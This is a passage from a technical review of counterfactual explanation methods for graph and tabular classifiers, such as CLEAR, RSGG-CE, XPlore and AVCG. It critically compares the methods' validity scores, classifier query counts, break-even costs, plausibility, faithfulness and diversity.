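The evidence is weaker for the other two data sets. The classifier gives an empty brain network the same label every time, so a method that always returned an empty network would be valid for every input with the other label. The two classes in ASD are nearly equal in size, so such a method would score about 0.5 if the classifier's labels were split the same way. CF² and CLEAR score close to that, at 0.46 and 0.47. But the classifier is right only 79% of the time on ASD, so its labels may be split less evenly than the true ones.

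On the molecules, CF² deleted almost all the bonds, the random explainer made about 31 edits, and CLEAR made about 27,000. All three had a validity of 0.85 to 0.87. Perhaps the classifier gives one label to almost anything that doesn't look like a molecule. The larger class contains 76.5% of the data, and the classifier disagrees with the true labels for 14% of the molecules, so it could assign up to 90.5% of them to that class, which makes a share of about 86% possible.

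The survey's fidelity scores cannot settle this question because two different patterns of failure would produce nearly the same score. Fidelity is the classifier's accuracy minus the share of outputs that get the input's true label. If every output got the label of the smaller class, fidelity would be 0.86 − 0.235, or 0.625. Failures scattered at random over the molecules would also produce about 0.62. The three methods' reported scores range from 0.61 to 0.65.

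If CLEAR succeeds for only one class, drawing several candidates and checking them would not help the other class either. For example, if CLEAR gives every graph a cycle, every candidate for a cyclic graph fails. Reporting validity separately for each class would reveal this, because the two figures would be close to 1 and 0 instead of both being near 0.53.

The survey's results for CLEAR on the molecules do not show whether checking five draws would help. It reports validities of 0.87, 0.85 and 0.85 for CLEAR@1, CLEAR@5 and CLEAR@15, but neither the discussion of the results nor the appendix on settings defines these names. For the random explainer, the number after the @ sign is the percentage of vertex pairs edited. For CLEAR, it could be the number of draws. If so, the scores cannot count an input as solved when any one draw is valid, because such a score should rise with more draws,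 and finding the valid draw would take queries, while the benchmark lists none. An average over all the draws would stay roughly level, as these figures do.

### G-CounteRGAN and RSGG-CE

In *Are Generative-Based Graph Counterfactual Explainers Worth It?*, presented at a workshop in Turin in September 2023, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo examine G-CounteRGAN, their adversarial network that treats a graph as a picture. They stress that it can sample several counterfactuals, but this advantage is of little use if the failures are concentrated in one class, and their later results give reason to worry about that.

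Prado-Romero and colleagues introduced RSGG-CE and ran ten-fold tests on a new Tree-Cycles set and on the ASD brain networks. The new set had 500 graphs of 28 vertices, with up to three cycles each. They chose this size because some rival methods were too slow for anything larger. RSGG-CE reached a validity of 0.885 on Tree-Cycles and 0.603 on the brain networks. CLEAR and G-CounteRGAN both scored between about 0.50 and 0.55, again the range a generator could reach by giving all its outputs the same label.

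RSGG-CE's score of 0.885 on Tree-Cycles is too high to come from success on only one class. If the two classes are about equally common, a method that succeeded on every graph in one class would still need to succeed on 77% of the other to reach that score. RSGG-CE must therefore have learned both to create cycles and to break them. Its score of 0.603 on the brain networks is less convincing, because the classes there make up 51.5% and 48.5% of the data, and a method could reach that score by succeeding on all of the larger class and only 18% of the smaller.

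RSGG-CE queries the classifier while it builds each graph, so its 0.885 is the success rate of a short search guided by a generator, not of unchecked generation. An unchecked version would return the first graph it sampled. Its graphs could be valid more often than the checked version's only if the later edits turned valid graphs into invalid ones. The published comparison doesn't separate the generator's contribution from that of the checks.

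The separation would be easy to make. One could sample one graph per input from the edge probabilities, run the classifier on each graph, and calculate the share that are valid without retrying failures. Doing the same with CLEAR would compare the two networks on equal terms.

### XPlore: following the classifier's gradient

A more recent comparison, in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), covers many more data sets. The paper introduces XPlore, which has no generator and is not trained in advance. XPlore searches for a counterfactual to one graph at a time by following the classifier's gradient.

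XPlore grew out of CF-GNNExplainer, which can only remove edges. CF-GNNExplainer multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by an adjustable number:

new entry = original entry × mask

Where the original entry is 0, the product is 0 for any mask. The gradient with respect to the mask is also 0, so the search gets no signal to add an edge even if one new edge would flip the label. De Sanctis and colleagues fixed this by making the edges themselves adjustable. Their search goes as follows:

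1. Assign each pair of vertices a number, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and add a little random noise. Assign each vertex feature a multiplier of 1.
2. Turn the numbers into a graph, with an edge wherever the sigmoid function of the number is at least 0.5.
3. Query the classifier. If the label has changed, keep this graph, provided it is closer to the original than any valid graph found so far.
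4. Adjust all the numbers and multipliers by gradient descent, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, such as 50, return the closest valid graph.

The loss that guides step 4 is:

L = −1[f(G′) = f(G)] × H(f(G′), f(G)) + β(‖A − A′‖ + ‖X − X′‖)

where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs for the candidate G′ and the original G, A and A′ are their adjacency matrices, and X and X′ are their vertex features. The bracket after the first minus sign equals 1 while the label is unchanged and 0 afterwards. As long as the label stays the same, the first term pushes the candidate away from it. Once the label flips, only the distance remains, and the search moves back towards the original in the hope of finding a closer counterfactual.

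Some counterfactuals are possible only if features can change as well as edges. If a classifier uses only the charge on the atoms, rearranging the bonds will not change its decision. XPlore can either switch features off or vary them continuously.

Under XPlore's published formulas, about half of all missing edges would be present in the first candidate graph. Each missing edge starts at 0 plus noise, and the sigmoid of 0 is exactly 0.5, the threshold for including an edge. Noise of +0.03 gives a value of 0.507 and adds the edge, while noise of −0.03 gives 0.493 and leaves it out. On Tree-Cycles, every tree would become cyclic before the search took a step. Users can prevent this with an optional matrix that lowers the starting numbers for chosen pairs of nodes, and the software may apply the threshold differently. If the software does follow the formulas, some of XPlore's successes are due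 more to the extra edges in the starting graph than to the gradient.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested XPlore on 13 real data sets and five synthetic ones, and report improvements in validity of up to 56.3% over earlier methods. This maximum is a poor guide to the typical gain. Across the data sets in their comparison, validity averages about 36% for CLEAR, 67% for RSGG-CE and 87% for XPlore. These averages weight all data sets equally, so a small synthetic set counts as much as a large collection of molecules.

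Methods that make more use of the classifier rank higher. CLEAR does not query it after training, RSGG-CE uses its labels to decide when to stop, and XPlore uses its gradients to decide what to change. But the methods also differ in many other ways, including which edits they can make, so we cannot tell from the averages how much of the 51-point gap between CLEAR and XPlore is due to queries. XPlore's 87% and CLEAR's 36% also reflect different kinds of failure. When XPlore fails, its list of valid graphs is empty, so the user knows it failed, whereas CLEAR returns a graph whether or not it is valid.

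An average of 36% is lower than random labels would give on data with two classes. The class shares could again be the reason. If 80% of the inputs have one label and a generator's outputs always get that label, its validity is only 20%. On unbalanced data, a generator that has learned nothing about the classifier can therefore score much worse or much better than chance, depending on which label its outputs get.

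### Whether the tests were fair to CLEAR

Much of the case against unchecked generation rests on CLEAR, but CLEAR was barely trained in the survey's test on molecules. Ma and colleagues had trained it for 1,000 passes through the data, while Prado-Romero and colleagues stopped after five because the data set was large. They acknowledge that this may have hurt the results. The network also had to predict 36,046 possible edges for molecules that have 26 on average, so fewer than one in a thousand should be present. After five passes it had evidently not learned to leave out the rest. This result should not count as a measure of what CLEAR can do.

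Too little training is a less convincing explanation for CLEAR's results on the other two data sets, where it had 600 passes. However, it had only 450 training graphs for Tree-Cycles and 91 for the brain networks. Ma and colleagues had reached a validity of 0.96 on IMDB-M, which contains 1,160 graphs in all, so CLEAR can work with a fairly small data set, though perhaps not with 91 graphs.

CLEAR's settings may also have been unsuitable. The survey's appendix lists the same learning rate, latent size and loss weights for all three data sets, even though one contains trees with 31 edges and another contains brain networks with 656. Prado-Romero and colleagues treated every method this way, using a single configuration for all data sets. However, bad settings probably harm a trained generator such as CLEAR more than DCE, which has almost no settings.

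A more serious objection is that CLEAR's label penalty depends on gradients from the classifier, and neither of the classifiers Prado-Romero and colleagues used provides them. For Tree-Cycles, they used a program that walks through the graph and reports a cycle if it can return to a vertex it has already visited. For the brain networks, they used a fixed rule about which regions are active together. Unless the benchmark's version of CLEAR trained on a differentiable substitute, the penalty could not train the generator to produce counterfactuals with the desired label.

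That would explain the one-sided results. Ma and colleagues found that validity dropped sharply when they removed the label penalty, and if CLEAR is trained without a usable penalty, nothing in its training would teach it to treat trees and cyclic graphs differently. On this reading, the figures of 0.53 and 0.47 are a reason for caution about using CLEAR with a classifier that offers no gradients, but poor evidence of how it performs with a neural network, the kind of classifier it was designed for.

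The loss of vertex order during decoding, which Prado-Romero and colleagues blame in their survey, cannot fully explain CLEAR's large edit distances. Shuffling the vertices of a brain network with 656 edges can produce at most 1,312 differences, when no new edge coincides with an old one, but CLEAR's average was 1,740. For Tree-Cycles the limit is 63, and CLEAR's average was 80. CLEAR must therefore have added a large number of edges in both cases.

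The low scores also come from a small group of researchers. Bardh Prenkaj co-authored the survey, the workshop paper on G-CounteRGAN, the RSGG-CE paper and the XPlore paper. A mistake in one implementation of CLEAR could have carried over from one comparison to the next, though the shared authorship is no reason to doubt the numbers. Three of the four papers also introduced a rival method.

Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck tried to reproduce CLEAR's original results in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, published in December 2025. They obtained a validity of 0.91 on IMDB-M, compared with the 0.96 that Ma and colleagues had reported. A generator whose outputs all got the same label could reach 0.91 only if 91% of the inputs had the other label. With a suitable classifier and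 its designers' settings, CLEAR can therefore produce unchecked counterfactuals that are valid about nine times out of ten.

Mohammadi and colleagues could confirm only one of the three original results. The data for Community were unavailable, and CLEAR ran out of memory on the molecules of Ogbg-molhiv, where Ma and colleagues had reported their highest validity, 0.98. CLEAR also ran out of memory on Mutagenicity, a set of 4,337 molecules, using a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. It did run on Mutag0, a subset with 2,301 molecules, where its explanations contained 19.3 edges on average, out of about 31 in a molecule, compared with about three for CF².

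In the same study, Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often removing the edges selected by CF² changed the prediction, a rate they liken to validity. It varied between 0.58 and 0.90, depending on the classifier's accuracy and how they had prepared the data. In another test, on a version of Tree-Cycles in which the classifier labels single vertices instead of whole graphs, the rate was 1.00. The survey had measured 0.47 for CF² on whole graphs. Deleting edges can take a vertex out of a cycle, but it cannot put a cycle into a tree. A validity score from one classifier and task is therefore a poor guide to another, and a bank that wanted to return unchecked counterfactuals would first have to measure the rate on its own classifier, separately for each direction of change.

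## Whether queries are saved or moved into training

An explainer that doesn't query the classifier when it explains an input may have queried it many times during training. In their survey, Prado-Romero and colleagues count 270,000 queries for training CLEAR on Tree-Cycles, because CLEAR made 600 passes through 450 training graphs and accessed each graph once per pass. CF² made 100 passes, which comes to 45,000 queries.

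These totals leave out tuning. A developer who tried ten settings for CLEAR would need 2.7 million queries. Tuning a search can take just as many queries. De Sanctis and colleagues chose XPlore's settings from a grid of 192 combinations, each with between 50 and 5,000 rounds of search. Every round queries the classifier, so running the grid on one graph takes 271,200 queries, slightly more than CLEAR's entire training.

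The number of classifier queries during training depends mainly on what the classifier labels. CLEAR's label penalty needs the classifier's output for each generated graph, and those graphs change with every pass. MCCE, L-GMVAE and the gradient-free version of CounteRGAN need the classifier's outputs only for real training records, which the developer can store. For 450 records, that takes 450 queries instead of 270,000.

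### The break-even point

If training takes T queries and the trained generator uses s fewer queries per input than a search, the generator uses fewer queries in total once it has explained more than T/s inputs.

On Tree-Cycles, the random-edit search OBS used 149.45 queries per input, so it would match CLEAR's 270,000 queries after about 1,807 inputs (270,000/149.45). The table gives the same calculation for all three data sets in the survey, with MACCS replacing OBS for the molecules because OBS never succeeded on them.

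| Data set | Search and its queries per input | CLEAR: training queries | CLEAR: break-even inputs | CF²: training queries | CF²: break-even inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | OBS, 149 | 270,000 | 1,807 | 45,000 | 301 |
| ASD (brain networks) | OBS, 348 | 54,600 | 157 | 9,100 | 26 |
| BBBP (molecules) | MACCS, 1,221 | 9,180 | 8 | 183,600 | 150 |

The Tree-Cycles test had far too few graphs for CLEAR to match OBS on total queries. Each round of cross-validation had 50 test graphs, so CLEAR averaged 5,400 training queries per graph explained, 36 times as many queries as OBS made.

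CLEAR's break-even point of eight molecules is misleading because it reflects only five passes of training. With the 1,000 passes that Ma and colleagues used, training on the same molecules would take 1.8 million queries, and the break-even point would be about 1,500 molecules.

The break-even point also depends on the search method. CLEAR breaks even after only 201 inputs when compared with DDBS, which used 1,343 queries per input on Tree-Cycles. DDBS uses the frequency of each edge in the data to guide its edits. Prado-Romero and Stilo (2022), in *GRETEL*, describe it as usually needing fewer queries than OBS, but in their test on Tree-Cycles it needed 812 and OBS only 158. The graphs in that test had 300 vertices and 44,850 possible edges, compared with 32 and 496 in the survey. OBS needed hardly any more queries on the larger graphs, although the classifier was also different.

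### Queries per valid counterfactual

The break-even calculation counts valid and invalid counterfactuals equally. OBS succeeded on 96% of the Tree-Cycles inputs, so it used about 156 queries per valid counterfactual. Only 53% of CLEAR's outputs were valid, so its break-even point rises to about 3,270 inputs when invalid counterfactuals are excluded.

Even then, the user would not know which of CLEAR's outputs were valid. Checking each output once adds one query per input and raises the break-even point by roughly 1%, to about 3,310.

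With T training queries, N inputs, validity v and one check per output, the number of queries per valid counterfactual is:

(T + N) / (v × N)

The next table applies this formula to Tree-Cycles. For random edits, T is zero.

| Method | 50 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, checked | 10,191 | 511 | 53 | 7.0 |
| CF², checked | 1,917 | 98 | 12 | 3.1 |
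| OBS | 156 | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Random edits, checked | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

After enough inputs, CLEAR uses far fewer queries in total than OBS, but never fewer than random edits, which had a validity of 55%. Compared with random edits, CLEAR's 270,000 queries reduced the average edit distance from 92 to 80 but did not improve validity. This comparison does not apply to the brain networks, where random edits never produced a valid counterfactual.

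Needing few queries per valid counterfactual also doesn't help users who get no valid counterfactual. With CLEAR, this probably happens for almost every graph that already contains a cycle. A developer could run OBS whenever CLEAR's output fails the check. If OBS did as well on those inputs as it does on average, the two methods together would succeed on about 98% of inputs. They would use fewer queries in total than OBS alone after about 3,450 inputs.

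### Reusing stored labels

On Tree-Cycles, DCE queried the classifier 501 times per input, once for each of the 500 stored graphs and once for the input. It repeated the 500 queries for the stored graphs with the next input, although those graphs' labels stay the same until the classifier changes.

If DCE kept those labels, it would need 500 queries once and then one per input. Explaining 50 graphs would take 550 queries instead of 25,050, and DCE would use fewer queries in total than OBS from the fourth input onwards. CLEAR with one check per output would always use 269,500 more queries than DCE, because it would need that many more at the start and both methods would then use one per input.

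The documentation for GRETEL, the software used for the survey's tests, lists an explainer called "dce_search_oracleless" but does not describe it. The name suggests that it uses labels already in the data set. If those are the true labels and not the classifier's, some of the graphs it returns could be invalid.

Even with stored labels, DCE has to measure the distance to every stored graph, and it took 37.5 seconds per molecule in the survey. It also needs access to the data, and Prado-Romero and Stilo point out that this may be impossible where privacy has to be protected.

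### Conflicting counts for CLEAR

The published query counts for CLEAR conflict. The survey lists zero per input, but Prado-Romero and colleagues reported 4,341.6 on Tree-Cycles and 5,339.455 on the brain networks in the paper that introduced RSGG-CE. That paper's main text does not specify what these figures include. GRETEL's documentation lists "oracle_calls" as a metric without defining it, and Prado-Romero and Stilo say only that the software tracks the calls an explainer makes to the classifier.

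The larger figures may be training queries divided among the test graphs. On Tree-Cycles, 4,341.6 queries for each of 50 test graphs make 217,080, which is close to the survey's training total of 270,000. Splitting the 101 brain networks into ten parts leaves one part with 11 graphs, and 5,339.455 queries for each of those make 58,734, compared with 54,600 in the survey.

G-CounteRGAN's counts fit this explanation even better. They are 1,321 on Tree-Cycles and 1,182.818 on the brain networks, which equal:

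66,000/50 + 1 and 13,000/11 + 1

A counter would produce exactly these averages if it recorded 66,000 or 13,000 queries during training and then one per test graph. CLEAR's recorded runtime on the brain networks also rose, from 0.45 seconds per graph in the survey to 276 seconds, as expected if the later figure included training.

GRETEL can store trained explainers, since its sample configuration includes a folder for them. If the survey's tests loaded a stored copy of CLEAR and the later tests trained a new one, the counter would show zero for the survey and thousands for the later tests.

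Other entries fit less well. CF² still has zero queries in the later results, although the survey counts 45,000 for its training on Tree-Cycles. MEG's runtime, edit distance and validity on Tree-Cycles match the survey's to the last published digit, even though the graphs now have 28 vertices instead of 32. The later results may therefore combine tests that counted queries differently, but the published papers and documentation do not establish the cause.

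This uncertainty affects the comparison with RSGG-CE, which used 121.66 queries per input on Tree-Cycles and 794.8 on the brain networks. If CLEAR's 4,341.6 queries came after training, CLEAR would need about 36 times as many as RSGG-CE on Tree-Cycles. If they came during training, only RSGG-CE would query the classifier for each new input.

RSGG-CE's reported average of 794.8 queries for the brain networks seems too low given its failure rate. A failed attempt should use about 6,000 queries there, and RSGG-CE failed on 39.7% of the inputs, so the failures alone should bring the average to nearly 2,400. Either the reported count must leave some queries out, or the software must query the classifier less often than the published algorithm states.

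Taken at face value, the count gives about 1,318 queries per valid counterfactual on the brain networks. OBS needed 348 in the survey and succeeded every time. On Tree-Cycles, RSGG-CE used slightly fewer queries per valid counterfactual, 137 compared with 156, but on smaller graphs and without counting its training queries.

### Counts from 2026

De Sanctis and colleagues again list zero queries for CLEAR. For RSGG-CE they report an average of 8.89 queries on a new set of 5,000 Tree-Cycles graphs with 28 vertices, far below the earlier 121.66. They define the metric as the number of calls needed "to generate a valid counterfactual explanation", so the average may leave out the 32% of inputs on which RSGG-CE failed. If each failure took about 350 queries, as the published algorithm implies, including them would raise the average to about 119.

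XPlore's count is 3.6 on the same graphs, and its averages range from 1.0 to 36.1 across the data sets. De Sanctis and colleagues interpret the count as the number of rounds before the best counterfactual appears. But that counterfactual can be identified as the best only after all 50 rounds, so XPlore still runs them all, with a query in each.

Such differences are common enough that *GRETEL 2.0* describes research on graph counterfactuals as lacking standard definitions and evaluation criteria.

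Tabei (2026) reports model use more clearly in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, counting calls to a large language model separately from queries to the classifier. The method, ReCo-MCTS, uses the language model to propose changes to an applicant's record, and the classifier labels the results. A tree search then selects which record to alter next. The method needs no training of its own.

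In the main version, each call to the language model requests five candidates, so 30 calls allow at most 150 classifier queries. The average was 126.6, because the method rejects rule-breaking candidates before querying the classifier and reuses the stored result when a record comes up again. Tabei counts every candidate in a batch as a separate query. Counting each batch as one query would understate C-CHVAE's total by a factor of 300, because it labels 300 candidates at a time.

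Tabei compared the method with DiCE on 400 applicants from four data sets:

| | ReCo-MCTS | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid counterfactuals per applicant | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| Classifier queries per applicant | 126.6 | 10,000 |
| Language-model calls per applicant | 30 | 0 |
| Seconds per applicant | 232.2 | 1.03 |

ReCo-MCTS used about 1.7 classifier queries per counterfactual, while DiCE used about 475. But ReCo-MCTS took 225 times as long per applicant, although the two methods ran in different computing environments. Either method can look far more efficient, depending on whether one reports queries or time, and Tabei explicitly declines to claim a general advantage in efficiency. DiCE did need many queries, since it returned nothing when Tabei stopped it after 150 or 1,000.

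### When queries are scarce

Prado-Romero and Stilo prefer explainers that make few queries because the cost of a prediction may be unknown. If a company charged one cent per query to its classifier, explaining a Tree-Cycles graph with OBS would cost $1.49, checking a finished counterfactual would cost one cent, and training CLEAR would cost $2,700.

A limit on the number of queries can be more restrictive than their price. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, OBS could explain six graphs a day, CLEAR's training would take 270 days, and DCE could label all 500 stored graphs in half a day. An outside auditor without gradient access probably couldn't use CLEAR anyway.

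Privacy can also limit queries. If a hospital uses another company's classifier, every query sends that company a patient's record or an altered version of it. A search sends many versions of one patient's record, and training a generator sends versions of many patients' records. Once the generator is trained, the hospital can run it internally and send only the finished counterfactual for checking. Tabei considers a different restriction, in which the explainer may query the classifier but may not see the training records. In that case, ReCo-MCTS can work with feature limits and summary statistics, but DCE and most trained generators cannot.

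Moving queries into training may be worthwhile for a service that has to answer immediately, even if it makes the total number of queries much larger. If each query takes a tenth of a second, an applicant waits about 15 seconds for OBS. CLEAR's training queries take 7.5 hours, but they can run overnight, and checking its output the next day takes a tenth of a second.

A method that makes fewer queries can still be slower. On Tree-Cycles, OBS took 0.07 seconds per graph and CLEAR took 2.47, because the classifier was a simple program and CLEAR's time went to other computations. CLEAR would become faster if each query took over 16 milliseconds longer, a delay that a remote classifier could easily add. On the brain networks, CLEAR was already faster, taking 0.45 seconds compared with 3.24 for OBS.

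When the classifier runs on the bank's own computers, queries usually take little computing time. In the 15 seconds MCCE ran on the Adult data, for example, the classifier could label up to a million records. There is then no reason to skip the one query that shows whether a counterfactual is valid. Even if that query cost one cent, it would be worth making for most loan decisions. Generating counterfactuals without checking them is easier to justify when nobody can reach the classifier, for example on a device without a connection or when outsiders have only a bank's past decisions.

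### When the classifier changes

All these calculations assume that the classifier stays the same. Tabei notes that learned generators typically need retraining when the underlying model changes. For a generator like CLEAR, retraining takes another 270,000 queries, and the count towards the break-even point starts again.

If a bank updated its classifier every month, CLEAR would have to explain about 1,807 inputs each month to match OBS on queries, or about 3,310 if the bank checked the outputs and counted only valid ones. OBS would need no preparation for the new classifier, and DCE would need 500 new labels. The bank might save queries by starting CLEAR's training from the old generator's weights. If 60 passes were enough instead of 600, retraining would take 27,000 queries, and CLEAR would match OBS after 181 inputs.

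The final check also helps the bank decide when to retrain the generator. If the share of valid counterfactuals falls after a classifier update, the bank can see this in the checks it already makes. Without them, it might not notice that the generator was still producing counterfactuals for the old classifier.

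## Whether valid counterfactuals are realistic, diverse and robust to retraining

Checking a counterfactual with the classifier confirms its label but little else. The classifier may have assigned that label only because the record is unlike anything in its training data. Even a realistic record may reflect what the generator learned and obscure which features the classifier relies on. Several sampled counterfactuals may be almost identical, and if the bank retrains its classifier, the new version may not assign the desired label to any of them.

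### Labels that flip for the wrong reason

A classifier labels every input, however strange. An explainer can therefore obtain the target label with an input that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the classifier was trained on.

In the Tree-Cycles tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, the classifier is a trained neural network and can be wrong, unlike the cycle-checking program in the earlier survey. CF-GNNExplainer flipped the label for 50% of the graphs, and all of those graphs started as trees. Since CF-GNNExplainer cannot create cycles, the classifier was wrongly labelling the remains of trees "cyclic".

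CF² had the same success rate, and again seems to have deleted every edge. Its successful edits always changed 0.491 of the graph. A tree with 28 vertices has 27 edges, so deleting all of them changes 27 of its 55 vertices and edges, or 0.491. On a similar data set with 64 vertices per graph, the same calculation gives 63/127, or 0.496, which also matches the published figure. The classifier apparently classifies a graph with no edges as cyclic, so these counterfactuals count as valid even though a user learns nothing about cycles from them.

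De Sanctis and colleagues looked for subtler cases by converting each graph into a list of numbers that describes its structure, then plotting the graphs on a flat map that places similar ones close together. Some of RSGG-CE's counterfactuals for trees got the label "cyclic" but stayed in the trees' part of the map, while XPlore's counterfactuals moved into the cyclic part. When the original graph was cyclic, both methods sometimes failed to reach the trees' part. De Sanctis and colleagues call one of XPlore's failures a significant error. They show individual examples but don't report failure rates.

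A counterfactual that appears among the trees on the map is not necessarily flawed. Adding one edge to a tree creates a real cycle but leaves the graph otherwise tree-like, as a minimal counterfactual should. The map can also be misleading, since it occasionally placed a CF-GNNExplainer output among the cyclic graphs.

XPlore's own edits are a bigger concern. It flipped every label on Tree-Cycles, but its changes averaged 2.7 times the size of the original graph, compared with 0.3 times for RSGG-CE. For a graph with 28 vertices and about as many edges, that is roughly 150 changes, most of which must be added edges. A graph with that many edges must contain a cycle, so the classifier is probably labelling many of XPlore's counterfactuals as trees when they are not.

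De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the out-of-distribution effect persists, and attribute it to the classifier's limited power and its lack of training against adversarial examples. They also propose a new measure, the cosine similarity between the descriptions of the original and the counterfactual, averaged over ten ways of describing a graph. This measures closeness to the original, not whether the counterfactual has reached the target class, so an unchanged graph would get a perfect score.

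### Realistic to a person or faithful to the classifier

A generative model can keep a search away from such oddities. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object that a second model then determines what looks realistic. The explanation therefore depends on both that model and the classifier.

In one experiment, a simple network was trained on handwritten digits to an accuracy above 90%, and three methods were used to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A search that looks for confident predictions returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so validity can't be used to choose which of them best explains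 its behaviour.

Realistic counterfactuals can miss a classifier's faults. Suppose an error in the training data has led a bank's classifier to approve loans whose amount ends in 7. A direct search might find that the bank would lend an applicant £10,007 but not £10,000. Few real applicants ask for such a sum, so a latent search would probably suggest a higher income instead. Both counterfactuals are valid, but only the first would reveal the fault. In practice, DiVE's realistic faces revealed only part of the gender bias in Rodríguez and colleagues' smile classifier.

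Plausibility matters because people may act on the advice. An applicant cannot have −6 prior offences or 0.51 overdue payments, even if those numbers faithfully reflect the classifier. Plausible counterfactuals also tend to be more robust, according to earlier work that Altmeyer and colleagues cite. This fits the results in *From Search to Sampling*, where GenRe did well even though its output was evaluated with a different classifier.

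Altmeyer and colleagues make the distinction precise:

plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y′)

faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′)

The first distribution describes the real records of the desired class. The second describes what the classifier, with its parameters θ, has learned about that class. To sample from it, they start with random numbers and repeat this step many times:

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + ε r

Here r is random noise, ε sets the step size, and the energy E is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the desired label. Each step moves the record towards a higher score, while the noise keeps the samples from all ending in the same place. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real records of the desired class.

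ECCCo searches for a counterfactual that has the right label, a low energy and only a small change from the original record. It also penalises records for which the classifier cannot rule out other labels, using held-out data to judge how much uncertainty is normal. ECCCo needs the classifier's gradients but no generative model, so its counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier allows, and they should look odd if the classifier has learned unrealistic patterns.

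The measure of faithfulness has a weakness, because the raw scores contain information that does not affect the decisions. Raw scores of 2 and 1 for two labels give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every record, and make the same decisions, but have different energies. The same counterfactual could then be faithful to one classifier and unfaithful to the other.

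The measure of implausibility can also score an unrealistic record as more plausible than a realistic one. Suppose the approved customers form three equal, compact groups at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. A record in one of the groups has an average distance of 0.67 from all approved customers. A record in the empty centre has an average distance of 0.58, so it counts as more plausible, although no real customer is near it.

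The most important property depends on the user. An applicant needs a valid suggestion that they can follow, and loses little if it doesn't reveal some of the classifier's quirks. A developer or auditor looking for faults needs to see those quirks, so they should also search for counterfactuals without a generative model.

### Near-copies among several draws

A variational autoencoder can learn to make all its draws for one applicant nearly identical. This failure is called posterior collapse, and its cause differs from that of mode collapse in adversarial networks. The training loss penalizes the encoder for putting information into the code. If the decoder can reconstruct the data well without that information, the loss is lowest when the code is pure noise and the decoder ignores it, so different codes produce the same output.

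Conditional autoencoders are especially prone to collapse of the code, because their decoders often receive the original record directly. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in conditional autoencoders made of linear layers, the correlation between the input and the desired output helps determine how much of the code collapses. Experiments with nonlinear networks in the same paper showed the same pattern.

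The simplest case has one input and one output, each with a variance of 1. If their correlation is ρ, the input leaves 1 − ρ² of the output's variance unexplained. With the standard loss, the code carries information only if this remainder exceeds the noise variance that the decoder assumes in its output. If that noise variance is 0.2, the autoencoder uses the code at a correlation of 0.5, where the remainder is 0.75, but the code collapses at a correlation of 0.95, where the remainder is about 0.10.

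Dang and colleagues studied networks that learn from known outputs, which counterfactual generators usually lack. But a counterfactual generator's distance penalty keeps its output close to its input, so the same tendency should appear.

Mahajan and colleagues' decoder receives only the code and the desired label, so it would give everyone the same counterfactual if it ignored the code completely. Even when it uses the code, its draws for one applicant can be too similar. If the encoder narrows its distribution to a standard deviation of 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler penalty is only about 1.8 per coordinate, and almost all the applicant's draws fall close together.

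*Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020) reviews the usual remedies for a decoder that ignores the latent code and finds a drawback in each. Reducing the weight of the KL penalty gives an improper statistical model unless the full weight is restored during training. Weakening the decoder forces it to rely on the code but tends to make the samples worse. Several other techniques constrain the autoencoder directly, but they were designed for standard autoencoders, not conditional ones.

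Rewarding diversity directly can favor invalid outliers. A common score is the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals. Four valid counterfactuals that are each 0.5 apart score 0.5. If an invalid outlier at a distance of 10 from the others replaces one of them, the score rises to 5.25, although the applicant now has fewer useful options. DiCE's determinant is less vulnerable because it can't exceed 1. For two counterfactuals, it is 0.94 at a distance of 3 and only 0.99 at 10.

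Results in *AVCG* show how misleading a diversity score can be. The comparison includes a standard conditional autoencoder that nobody had trained to satisfy the classifier. It had the highest diversity on all four tabular data sets but the lowest validity:

| Data set | Conditional autoencoder: diversity | Conditional autoencoder: validity | AVCG-R: diversity | AVCG-R: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
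| Adult | 2.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 2.03 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Spam | 2.52 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

On the Adult dataset, the autoencoder's records varied widely, but the classifier assigned fewer than a quarter of them to the target class. A fairer diversity score would measure distances only between valid, plausible counterfactuals.

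### AVCG: one generator for many classifiers

AVCG is a variational autoencoder that prepares for retraining by learning from many versions of the classifier. Its generator g receives the record x, the desired label y′ and a random code z. Training minimises the sum over all records of:

−E_z E_θ[log P_θ(y′ | g(x, y′, z))] + KL(q(z|x, y′) ‖ p(z)) + λ E_z[d(g(x, y′, z), x)]

The last two terms are the usual penalties for using the code and for distance from the original. The first term differs from Mahajan and colleagues' label penalty because it averages over classifiers θ as well as codes. A counterfactual gets a penalty of 1.20 if one classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, but only 0.51 if both give it 0.6. Because the logarithm heavily penalises a very low probability from any one classifier, training favours counterfactuals that all of them assign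 to the target class.

The classifiers come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a trained network. Each pattern of switched-off parts, called a mask, gives a slightly different classifier. AVCG-B draws new masks throughout training and treats them as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of classifiers that fit the data. AVCG-R uses a fixed set of masks and keeps only those that perform almost as well as the best one:

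loss(θ) ≤ best loss + ε

Statisticians call such a collection of near-equals a Rashomon set.

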